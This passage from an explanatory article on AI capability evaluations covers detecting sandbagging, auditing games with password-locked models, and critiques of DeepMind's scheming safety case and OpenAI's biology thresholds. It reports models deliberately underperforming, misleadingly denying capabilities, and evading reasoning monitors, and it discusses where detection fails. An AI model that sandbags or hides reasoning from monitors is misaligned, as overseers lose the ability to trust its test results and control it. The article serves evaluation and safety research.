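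A denial can also be misleading even when it is true. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no internet access, but when the researcher told it to search the code-sharing site GitHub for projects about "delicious fish", it produced a list. For "rotten fish", it replied that it couldn't search the site. In another case, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer said it had no internet access when the researcher wanted photos of themselves, although other copies had been browsing Wikipedia. The researcher then asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, and it clicked on the text editor next to it, which would look like a slip in a log of failed runs.

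Anthropic makes no claim about how often this happens or why. An evaluator should treat an untested denial of capability like a refusal. Rerunning the task on a helpful-only model may not show whether the capability is missing, because such models often still behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

### Scores below chance

Psychologists face a similar problem with patients who exaggerate their symptoms. One method is to give the patient a multiple-choice test. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score at about chance level, so someone who scores well below that must be recognizing the right answers and avoiding them.

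*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. The questions covered four subjects and had ten options each, so guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

The models failed to trigger the alarm for different reasons. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform and repeated their earlier answers on 61% to 89% of the questions. Llama changed its answers, but it favored certain positions in the list and chose option E or F 58% of the time. Its score on physics questions whose correct answer was E therefore rose by 33 percentage points when it was supposed to do badly. When Qwen and Phi were told to pick the least likely option, their scores fell as low as 2% to 3%, so they were able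 to avoid right answers even though the general instruction to underperform didn't lead them to do so.

Cacioli suggests comparing how often a model picks each answer position under normal and suspicious conditions, which would have exposed Llama. The models tested were small and were following an explicit instruction, so a more capable model might behave differently. Below-chance scores are also rare among people who fake symptoms, so testing for them is a good way to confirm a suspicion but a poor way to rule one out.

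On a test of 20 questions with ten options each, a model that guesses at random would get every question wrong 12% of the time, so even a score of zero would be weak evidence that the model is holding back. The test needs at least 29 questions to bring that chance below 5%. Comparing scores with chance doesn't work for the server task, because guessing almost never succeeds there and no score can be noticeably lower than chance.

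### Answers that don't fit the ability level

Failing easy questions while passing hard ones can also reveal that a model is holding back. Suppose a model of a given ability has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly, 50% for a medium one and 10% for a hard one. The probability that it gets only the hard one wrong is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 40.5%. The probability that it gets only the easy one wrong is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5%. Both patterns score two out of three, but the second is 81 times less likely.

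Person-fit statistics extend this to a whole test. If x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of a correct answer at the model's estimated ability, the evaluator adds up over all the questions

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

and then calculates

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / standard deviation of l

A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern of answers is improbable for a model of that ability.

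Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests where refusing counts as correct. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every request, and in others only to one category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. They set the alarm to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those that depended on a phrase, but only 35% of those that changed every answer. A model that changes all its answers in the same direction looks like an ordinary model with a different level of ability.

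A second check compared the model's ability, estimated from 40 questions, with an earlier estimate. It flagged 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. The second check requires an honest earlier result, which a developer won't have if the model is new or has sandbagged on every test of the skill.

Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance that a model is sandbagging at 10%. If the model would sandbag selectively, and the person-fit test had a 90% chance of catching it, a pass lowers the chance of sandbagging to 1.2%. If it would sandbag uniformly, a pass lowers the chance only to 7.4%. A flag would raise the chance of selective sandbagging only to 50%, because honest models are much more common in this example.

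The figures may not carry over to dangerous capabilities. These models were prompted to exaggerate their caution rather than hide a skill, and nobody had trained them to avoid detection. The method would also miss a model that held back only on the harder tasks.

### Choosing an answer that the model failed to write

If a model leaves something out of an answer, the evaluator can show it a better answer and see whether it recognizes the improvement. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) did this with a test of how well models support people in a mental-health crisis. Clinicians had written weighted criteria for each conversation, such as directing the person to a suitable crisis service.

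For each criterion that a model had failed, the researchers paired its reply with one that met the criterion. They asked the model which reply was better to send, without saying how the two differed. Separately, they showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. They tested 22 models on 120 conversations, and excluded one model from the main analysis because it often couldn't tell a deliberately weak reply from a clinician's.

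In 85.0% of cases, weighted by importance, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but didn't consider it the better message. It couldn't tell the two replies apart in only 4.1%. Most of the omissions therefore don't look like failures to understand the criterion. They don't look like sandbagging either, since the models often argued that leaving the material out was right.

Recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one, so this test gives an upper bound on ability. In 300 conversations, a model had preferred the better reply and correctly named what its own reply lacked. When researchers gave the model its own explanation and asked it to try again, the new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time.

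An evaluator could adapt the test for the security agent by showing it pairs of attack plans and asking it to pick the one plan in each pair that would work. If the agent chose correctly about half the time over many pairs, it would probably lack the relevant knowledge. If it nearly always chose correctly, it would have that knowledge but might still be unable to devise a working plan. If it chose correctly in five or fewer of 20 pairs, which would happen 2% of the time by guessing, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that it was avoiding the right answer.

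### Fine-tuning as a test

Behavioral checks can miss a model that underperforms convincingly. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples, may reveal its ability without the evaluator first having to prove that it was hiding anything. The evaluator trains the model to do the task as well as possible, then tests it on similar tasks that weren't in the training set.

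Redwood Research explains why training might stop a model from holding back. A sandbagging model reasons along the lines of "this is an evaluation, so I should do badly". If dropping that reasoning improves the model's results in training, the training will probably remove it. This should take only a few examples, because learning not to hold back is a simple change, much like learning not to refuse. The argument depends on three conditions.

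For training to remove underperformance, the model has to underperform during training. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model sandbags on only one of them, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, where training may never affect it. The risk grows if the evaluator makes the training tasks different from the test tasks, perhaps to avoid teaching the skill.

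The training signal also has to penalize underperformance. If people grade the model's work, they must be able to tell its best effort from a weaker one. If the model learns from human demonstrations, the demonstrations have to be at least as good as the model's own best work. They may not be, because models can succeed in unusual ways. On one test of AI research, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like people might make them worse. People can partly compensate by spending a week demonstrating a task that an agent does in five minutes.

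Finally, training has to remove the behavior it penalizes, and it may not if the developer has too few demonstrations. If the model holds back on one training task in 200, fixing that would raise its average score by at most half a percentage point, so training may do little to stop it. Reinforcement learning also can only reward good attempts that the model makes. An evaluator can sometimes help by suggesting an approach and checking that the model carries it out properly.

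Redwood Research argues that sandbagging is difficult for a model under these conditions. Ordinary training is likely to remove the habit if the model holds back on many tasks, and if it holds back on only a few, its results may look odd beside its other abilities. This argument is weaker for unusual skills, where nobody knows what score to expect.

A developer could skip this training by showing that the model is unlikely to sandbag, for instance because it can't work out how. Redwood Research thought this was true of the models available when it wrote its analysis, but it is no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected in adversarial tests that instructed it to.

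### Tests on models built to hide abilities

Researchers can check whether fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities by building models that hide a known one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and auditors tried to identify which were sandbagging. Two models underperformed unless the input contained a password, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking challenges. The password gave no help with the tasks, so the improvement it produced showed that the models already had the ability. The other three models were benign, although two had harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-reasoning.

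In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours but couldn't train the five models, and they classified only one correctly. They flagged all three benign models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Reading transcripts misled them, and so did trying different prompts, because seemingly irrelevant prompts could raise a benign model's score as much as a sandbagger's.

Auditors' expectations can lead them to misjudge a model. The auditors compared five suspect models with a small model they knew to be benign. One of the five was a copy of that small model, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The auditors expected more from a larger model, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious.

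Asking the models directly didn't work either, because the sandbaggers gave incriminating answers no more often than the benign models did. *Did you lie?* (2026), which asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, helps explain why a confession would have meant little. The ordinary Llama model from which the red team made Cedar and Oak falsely confessed on three of the questions, including one about sandbagging on hacking tasks. A smaller Llama model made six false confessions, while three models from other families made none.

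In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. They trained each suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, then measured how its score changed on the rest of the test. This exposed Cedar, whose scores rose above the level its password unlocked. The auditors ran out of time to try this training on hacking tasks, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 36 percentage points. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because a benign model had also gained 10 points on a set of science questions.

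Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. A detector has to avoid flagging models that aren't sandbagging, whereas training only has to ensure that no model underperforms. They note that earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), had also restored hidden abilities with a few demonstrations. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had worked in some earlier studies, often with data more similar to the test, but it restored no hidden abilities in their study.

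These results warrant caution because a model that responds to a password may be easier to fix than one that underperforms to achieve some goal. The method also needs a correct demonstration, and a developer testing its most capable model may have no stronger model to provide one. Open-ended work such as research may have no clearly correct demonstration.

Training can also restore performance without making a model averse to sandbagging. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, some models underperformed because they were following their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Training raised their scores by making them worse at following system prompts in general, so it might not work on a model that holds back for some other reason.

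### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

If a model fails a task before training and succeeds afterward, the evaluator needs to know whether it could already do the task. This matters less if the attacker named in the inability claim can also train the model, for instance because its weights are public. The claim is then false if the attacker could afford the same training. But if the attacker can use the model only through the developer's website, success after training counts against the claim only if the model was already hiding the ability.

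Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose distinguishing the two by whether a model could produce a correct answer within a practical budget of attempts and computing. The budget matters because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so nearly any answer is possible with unlimited attempts. Training elicits a capability if it makes an answer already within that budget more common, and creates one if it brings a new answer within the budget.

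A large gain doesn't show which of these happened. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal result of training obeys

q(A) / q(B) = [p(A) / p(B)] × e^((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

Here p and q are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, R is its reward, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose the agent finds a working attack in 0.1% of attempts, a working attack earns 1 more point of reward than a failed one, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of success by e^10, or about 22,000, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 96%. The agent has learned no new attack, and an evaluator who made several thousand attempts would probably have seen it succeed before training. If the original success rate had been one in a trillion, the same training would have raised it to only about one in 45 million.

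The boundary therefore moves with the number of attempts in the claim, as it did for pass@k.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learned from its training data. Before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records how surprising it finds the correct answer, measured in bits. The evaluator then subtracts the average surprise of the fully trained model on new examples, and adds up the differences:

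EDL = Σ (surprise at example i before training on it − final surprise on new examples)

Suppose two models each start at 5 bits of surprise per example and end at 1 bit after 100 examples. If one drops to 1 bit after the first example, its surprise above that final level totals 4 bits. If the other improves steadily, its total is about 200 bits. They have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to learn far more from the data, as one would expect if the first already had most of the ability.

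Evaluators can make three comparisons to judge whether training revealed an ability or taught it.

| Comparison | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Whether the examples contained enough information to teach the task | Whether the model was holding back or had misunderstood what the task required |
| A weaker model with the same starting score | Whether the same training would help a model that really is at that level | Whether the suspect simply learns faster |
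| Performance on untrained tasks | Whether the gain could have come from the content of the examples | Whether a model that shows no wider gain is sandbagging selectively |

**Amount of data.** A complicated skill should take many examples to teach. If a task draws on 20 separate concepts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 72 examples on average to cover them all. If a single demonstration produces a large gain on such a task, the model probably already had most of the ability.

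However, that doesn't prove the model was sandbagging. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?" A model may know all three and need only one example to learn which kind of response the evaluator wants. Learning the right format can also cause a rapid early gain, so they recommend scoring only the answer. An evaluator could also train a copy of the model on examples in the right format with the answers shuffled. If the copy improves as much as the model trained on correct answers, the correct answers didn't cause the gain.

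In the auditing game, nearly every model became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. Test tasks therefore have to differ enough from the demonstration that copying it won't work.

The size of the gain from training doesn't reliably measure how much a model was hiding. Oak gained about 36 points from training, but its password unlocked only 13. The other 23 might have come from learning, or from an ability that the password didn't unlock. Some of the gain may also have been luck, because the auditors kept whichever stage of training improved the test score most, much like reporting the best of twenty prompts.

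An evaluator can compare the suspect with a weaker, honest model that starts at the same score. Suppose training raises the suspect's score from 20% to 60%, while the same examples raise the honest model's from 20% to 30%. The suspect has gained 30 more points than the honest model, and the examples alone don't seem to explain that difference. Without the comparison, the evaluator might have attributed all 40 points to hidden ability. The correction can be large, since one demonstration raised the auditors' trusted model by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

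The suspect could still have gained the extra 30 points because it learns faster, which is likely if it is a larger model. One honest model may also be a poor guide to another. In the auditing game, benign models differed in which prompts they responded to, so comparisons with the trusted model were misleading. It would be better to compare the suspect with several matched models, ideally including an earlier version of the suspect from before it had any reason to hold back.

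**Transfer to untrained tasks.** If a model has a general habit of holding back, training that habit away on one task should raise its scores on others too. Training Cedar on a single science question raised its score by 17 points on hacking and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. A science question doesn't teach tic-tac-toe, so the training must have revealed an ability to play that Cedar already had.

It is harder to tell whether a model was hiding such an ability on purpose. The auditors' trusted model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks after training on one programming example, as much as it gained from a reasoning example, so this kind of transfer doesn't prove sandbagging. A model can also be sandbagging on a subject that doesn't improve when it is trained on another. Oak improved by 7 points on reasoning tasks after training on one of them, but didn't improve on hacking, the only subject on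 which it was sandbagging. An evaluator worried about one dangerous skill therefore has to train the model on that skill.

### If the model still fails after training

A model that continues to fail after good training provides stronger evidence of inability than one that has only failed ordinary tests. Let π be the evaluator's initial probability that the model has the skill, u the chance that it would sandbag if it did, and f the chance that training would fail to stop it. If the model fails every attempt both before and after training, the floor from the last section becomes

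πuf / (πuf + 1 − π)

If π is 50% and u is 10%, the floor is 9% without training. If training removes sandbagging nine times in ten, f is 10% and the floor falls to 1%. This assumes sandbagging is the only hidden cause of failure, because training can't repair a broken server or supply a missing tool.

The evidence for such a low f is thin. Training restored both sandbagging models in the final auditing game, but two successes out of two are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%, which would put the floor at 7%. Bringing that upper limit below 10% would take 29 successes in a row, from models that underperform in different ways. Cedar and Oak came from the same Llama model, and the red team deliberately made both underperform. Redwood Research thinks even a few varied examples would help because, by its argument, training should work whatever causes a model to hold back.

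## Judge the finished argument: two published cases

Repeated attempts, better set-ups and training can strengthen the evidence that a model failed because it lacked the ability, but some doubt will remain. A safety case has to support a decision about using the system despite that doubt. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published an argument that a model lacked a dangerous capability, with enough detail for an outsider to check it against the six causes of failure.

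### Google DeepMind on scheming

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, for use inside the company. Six outside researchers spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case, and released their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. As they describe it, the argument has two premises:

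1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

Five tasks tested stealth. In one, the model had to do something subversive, remove the traces and avoid detection afterward. In another, it had to word forbidden content so that an automated monitor would miss it. The others covered strategic rule-breaking, patterns of oversight and covertly swaying a person's decision. Eleven more tasks tested situational awareness, and in most of them the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer.

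Gemini did badly on the first two stealth tasks and on the situational-awareness tasks. The main exception was covert persuasion, where the models DeepMind tested swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether results like these would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave their verdicts in words because exact probabilities would have been highly subjective.

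| Claim | Support for stealth | Support for situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The tasks on removing traces and evading a monitor provided the best evidence. Failure at strategic rule-breaking was less informative, because a model that plans badly would also fail at it. The reviewers thought the last two stealth tasks counted slightly against DeepMind's claim.

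Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests required the model to notice the same thing, that it couldn't finish its job without changing a configuration file. Suppose an unaware model fails such a task 99% of the time, and an aware model that is clumsy with tools fails it 60% of the time. Nine independent failures would raise the probability that the model is unaware from 50% to 99%. If the nine tasks are really one task in different forms, the failures would raise it only to 62%.

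Elicitation was another weak point. According to the reviewers, DeepMind used no technique to counter sandbagging or to bring out hidden abilities, and didn't look inside the model for signs of them. It also mainly tested the model by itself, but in real use a model may have memory, extra tools and documents about the company, which could give it some of the awareness it lacked in the test.

Testing two abilities gives the argument some protection, because the conclusion holds if either branch is right, but sandbagging could spoil both branches at once. If each branch has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. If half of each branch's 20% comes from a shared cause such as sandbagging, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 11%.

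Sandbagging also makes the argument circular. A model with no awareness of its situation would hardly know to hold back, so its failures would be genuine, but a model with some awareness might fail on purpose. The test results would look the same either way. DeepMind therefore needed other evidence to rule out deliberate failure, such as results from training the model on the tasks, and the reviewers found none.

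The reviewers also disputed the first premise, that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. The Knight Capital example is weakened by the size of the loss, which falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. Both cases show that one ordinary change can get past human oversight and do enormous damage, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model could succeed without stealth.

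The premise also depends on oversight in another way. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model would need comparable skill. This makes the case partly a control argument, because a model would need less stealth if people checked its work less carefully than they check a colleague's.

DeepMind had raised many of these doubts itself. It acknowledged that AI agents might work faster than people can check, have more chances to cause harm and face weaker oversight for economic reasons. It said its tests might be too hard or too specific, and that sandbagging, poor elicitation or a model's awareness of being tested could have lowered the scores. It described some thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary" and advised taking the human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt". Even so, it expected the case to hold for Gemini's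 immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no response from the company. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one or meant it as research. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and releasing its tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

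One of the reviewers' objections would apply to any developer. In other industries, engineers may have to show that the probability of a catastrophic failure is around one in a billion. By the earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials, that would take about three billion trials without a failure. Behavioral tests alone can't provide that, so the reviewers also wanted evidence such as formal analysis, operating experience and checks on how the developer builds and updates its systems.

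### OpenAI on biological design

OpenAI's case is about misuse. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction as stand-ins for parts of this ability.

| Test | What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only Astra |
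|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsid packaging | How well variants of a viral shell used to deliver genes will package | 0.600 | 0.528 | No separate score in the text |
| SHP2 function | How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cell entry | Which bat coronaviruses can enter cells using different mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid evolution | Which mutations will appear next in a bacterial virus and its host's DNA | 9.40 (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 |

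Astra missed all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. Refusals probably don't explain the last three results, because the helpful-only model also fell well short. The other possible causes need to be checked more closely on each test.

**Capsid packaging.** The model gets 5,000 sequences with known results and predicts results for another 1,100. The score measures how well it ranks those 1,100, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Astra scored 0.528. If the sequences are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.48 to 0.57, so the gap probably isn't due to luck in which sequences were chosen.

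One poor choice of method early in the run could explain the shortfall, because it would affect all 1,100 predictions, and another run might avoid it. An expert could tell which run was better by holding back some of the 5,000 known results and checking the predictions against them. Astra also worked on a CPU, which may have ruled out methods that need a graphics processor. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, almost exactly the same as Astra, so both models may have reached the limit of what the data and the computer allowed rather than the limit of their own ability. A simple baseline scored 0.288, and Astra covered about three-quarters of the distance from there to the threshold.

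**SHP2 function.** OpenAI had measurements for 411 mutations and gave the model about half of them. The score, R², is the share of variation in the remaining measurements that the model's predictions explain. Astra's 0.40 is well below 0.60, though the 0.05 difference between Astra and the helpful-only model shows that the score can vary between versions. Measurement noise also limits how high any system could score, and OpenAI reports no estimate of that limit.

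The threshold is also hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher uses the predictions to pick the most promising tenth of a large set of variants. If the results follow a bell curve and the predictions are well calibrated, an R² of 0.40 means about 41% of the picks would really belong in the top tenth, compared with about 54% at an R² of 0.60 and 10% for random picks. A model can therefore be quite useful while scoring below the threshold.

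**Cell entry.** The data cover three viruses and receptors from 35 mammals, so there are at most 105 pairings. A shortfall of 0.30 looks too large to come from a few mistakes. But the score is a composite, and in its text OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined the parts or what a simple baseline would score. With only three viruses, it is also hard to know how well the result would apply to others.

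**Phage–plasmid evolution.** The model assigns a number to every possible mutation, and the test converts these numbers into probabilities. If the score is an average of natural logarithms, the helpful-only model gave the mutations that actually occurred about one twenty-fourth of the probability that the threshold requires. The scoring method also penalizes overconfidence, so a model that ranked the mutations well but made its probabilities too extreme could get a poor score. An error in scaling might therefore be mistaken for ignorance of biology.

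The threshold may also be unfair to the model. OpenAI based it partly on a baseline that, by the company's description, uses mutations seen in other lines of the experiment, while the model is given only earlier results from the line it is predicting. If that description is right, the baseline had more information than the model.

OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It consulted 14 outside experts for the last three tests, but its text doesn't report how much they disagreed. The text also omits the number of runs behind each score, the margin of error and the token budget. A reviewer needs these figures to judge whether a few more attempts or a larger token budget would have changed the result, especially for capsid packaging.

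Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because Astra can sandbag undetected when told to. In one test, OpenAI gave the model 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. When told to underperform, the model cut its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it was also told to evade detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

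Astra did this under instruction, so the experiment doesn't suggest that it held back on the biology tests. But the experiment does mean that innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that Astra didn't hold back. A helpful-only model might hold back too. Fine-tuning on the tasks was the most effective remedy in the auditing games, but OpenAI's account of the four tests doesn't mention it.

The four tests also cover only one bottleneck, the design of biological parts. OpenAI names creative ideas as another, and an expert who already has good design software might benefit more from help with ideas. The next system card, for GPT-6.2, includes some broader tests. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one in which a model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out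 alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI again rated the model High in biology, one level below Critical.

The protein-binding test described earlier, which OpenAI is retiring, shows how misleading a low score can be. Only one protein in each set of five was correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%. The test covers 492 binding sites, so the drop is unlikely to be bad luck. Astra may have approached the task differently, perhaps by choosing too many proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models bind across five targets. Designing a protein is a different task from picking one out of a set, but this evidence shows that these models had useful knowledge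 about binding despite the 0.0% score.

### Can an evaluation set an upper bound?

OpenAI says in the same system card that its evaluations give a lower bound on what the model might do, and that better prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more. But an inability argument requires an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current methods can't provide one, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has brought out everything a model can do.

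Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded on 5% of the tasks. With better scaffolding, the same model succeeded on 71% in a single attempt and on all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with some of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the rest from information it finds while working. Fine-tuning doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody can supply training examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

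The AI Security Institute takes a more favorable view, considering its template for inability arguments good enough for systems with low capabilities. It says confidence should fall as scores approach a dangerous threshold, because it then matters more whether the tests measure the right thing, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging.

Much of this disagreement is about whose abilities the bound has to cover. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse, provided they are better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to a helpful-only model or the ability to fine-tune, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights. If the model acts on its own, evaluators would have to be as good at using its abilities as the model itself is.

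DeepMind's claim about scheming is therefore harder to support than a claim about an attacker with $1,000. OpenAI's Critical claim falls in between. It concerns help for human experts, but OpenAI's threat models include state programs, which could probably put more effort into elicitation than a company does before a launch.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed tests can't prove a limit on everything a model might ever do, but a safety case needs only a narrower claim, which a large enough gap between the score and the threshold can support. OpenAI can make little use of this argument for capsid packaging, where Astra's score was already 88% of the threshold.

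### When "cannot" is not established

A developer that can't show that a model lacks a capability can still require a safety margin, limit how long the result counts, assume the model has the capability, or rely on safeguards.

**Safety margins.** One way to choose a margin is to ask how much better elicitation might raise the score. Suppose it multiplies the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by g. To stay below a threshold T after that improvement, a test score s has to satisfy

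s / (1 − s) < T / (g × (1 − T))

The table applies this to a threshold of 50%, using three improvements that researchers have seen with the same model.

| Improvement | g | Test score needed to stay below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games, from 13.3% to 38.3% | About 4 | Below 20% |
| GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, from 5% to 71% | About 47 | Below 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra on puzzle games, from 62.7% to 99.9% | About 600 | Below 0.2% |

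The formula is crude because elicitation doesn't raise the odds equally on every task, but it shows that a developer who claims a margin is also claiming that nobody will find an improvement larger than a certain size. An evaluator who has already tried several harnesses can defend a smaller g than one who stopped at the first that worked.

**Expiry dates and retesting.** DeepMind's four months was an expiry date, but the reviewers wanted one tied to measurable events. They suggested reassessing the case after a model update, a jump in test scores, a wider deployment or new information about threats. They also pointed out that the developer is usually working to improve the abilities that the model must lack for the case to hold, since planning and awareness of context make a product more useful.

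Past scores don't reliably predict how long a margin will last. The SHP2 function score rose from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.40 for Astra, and two more rises of that size would reach the threshold. The capsid packaging score didn't change. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous capability could appear at the same time as its expected warning signs, or without them, so testing each new model is safer than projecting a trend.

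Retesting can also uncover problems unrelated to ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology from earlier models rather than a distinct step up. But with its filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. A safety case for GPT-6.2 Astra that relied on GPT-6 Astra's refusals would have been wrong about the early version.

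**Treating the capability as present.** Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, L the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. Acting as if the capability were present makes sense when

p > C / L

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, a probability above 1% is enough to justify adding them. In the example of the agent that failed every attempt but had a 10% chance of suppressing its skill, the probability never fell below 9%, so the developer should add the safeguards. The developer can decide this without believing that the model is dangerous, because the tests haven't made the danger unlikely enough to go without them.

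OpenAI has made several decisions of this kind. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer on a user's behalf, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the safeguards for that level as a precaution. It then gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating.

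A year later, OpenAI faced a similar decision about Astra's hacking skills. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after early tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened its security controls, began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal uses that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Less than four weeks later, after more testing, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one of those tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then took another 12 to adapt it to the official release. If OpenAI had waited for proof, people inside the company would have kept using a model with this ability under weaker controls.

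OpenAI applied a different standard to biology. It acted on hacking because it couldn't rule the capability out, but it decided against Critical safeguards for biology because no score crossed a preliminary threshold. The evidence was probably stronger for hacking, since Astra's results there were far above those of earlier models. But a missed threshold doesn't by itself rule a capability out, and a reviewer could fairly ask OpenAI how likely it thought a Critical biology capability was after the four tests.

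Once a developer accepts that a model may be dangerous, it has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. Before Astra's release, OpenAI planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. The other safeguards include refusals, filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop it.

Such an argument still needs to claim that the model can't evade the monitors. OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade one by asking it to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while it was doing programming work. Astra solved problems, but a monitor caught it every time. OpenAI inferred that the model can't conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text. However, the developers had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics. A monitor without that instruction might have done worse, so the evidence for this claim needs the same scrutiny as the evidence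 about biology.

### A reviewer's checklist

These questions apply to any inability argument. The first two causes usually take the least effort to check. Missing ability comes last because it is a sound conclusion only once the others look unlikely.

| Cause | What to ask | If the developer has no good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Broken test | Has a known solution passed? Could noise or missing information keep any system below the threshold? | Give the result no weight until someone repairs the test. |
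| Refusal or block | Did a helpful-only model take the test with the filters off? | Count refused and blocked tasks as successes. |
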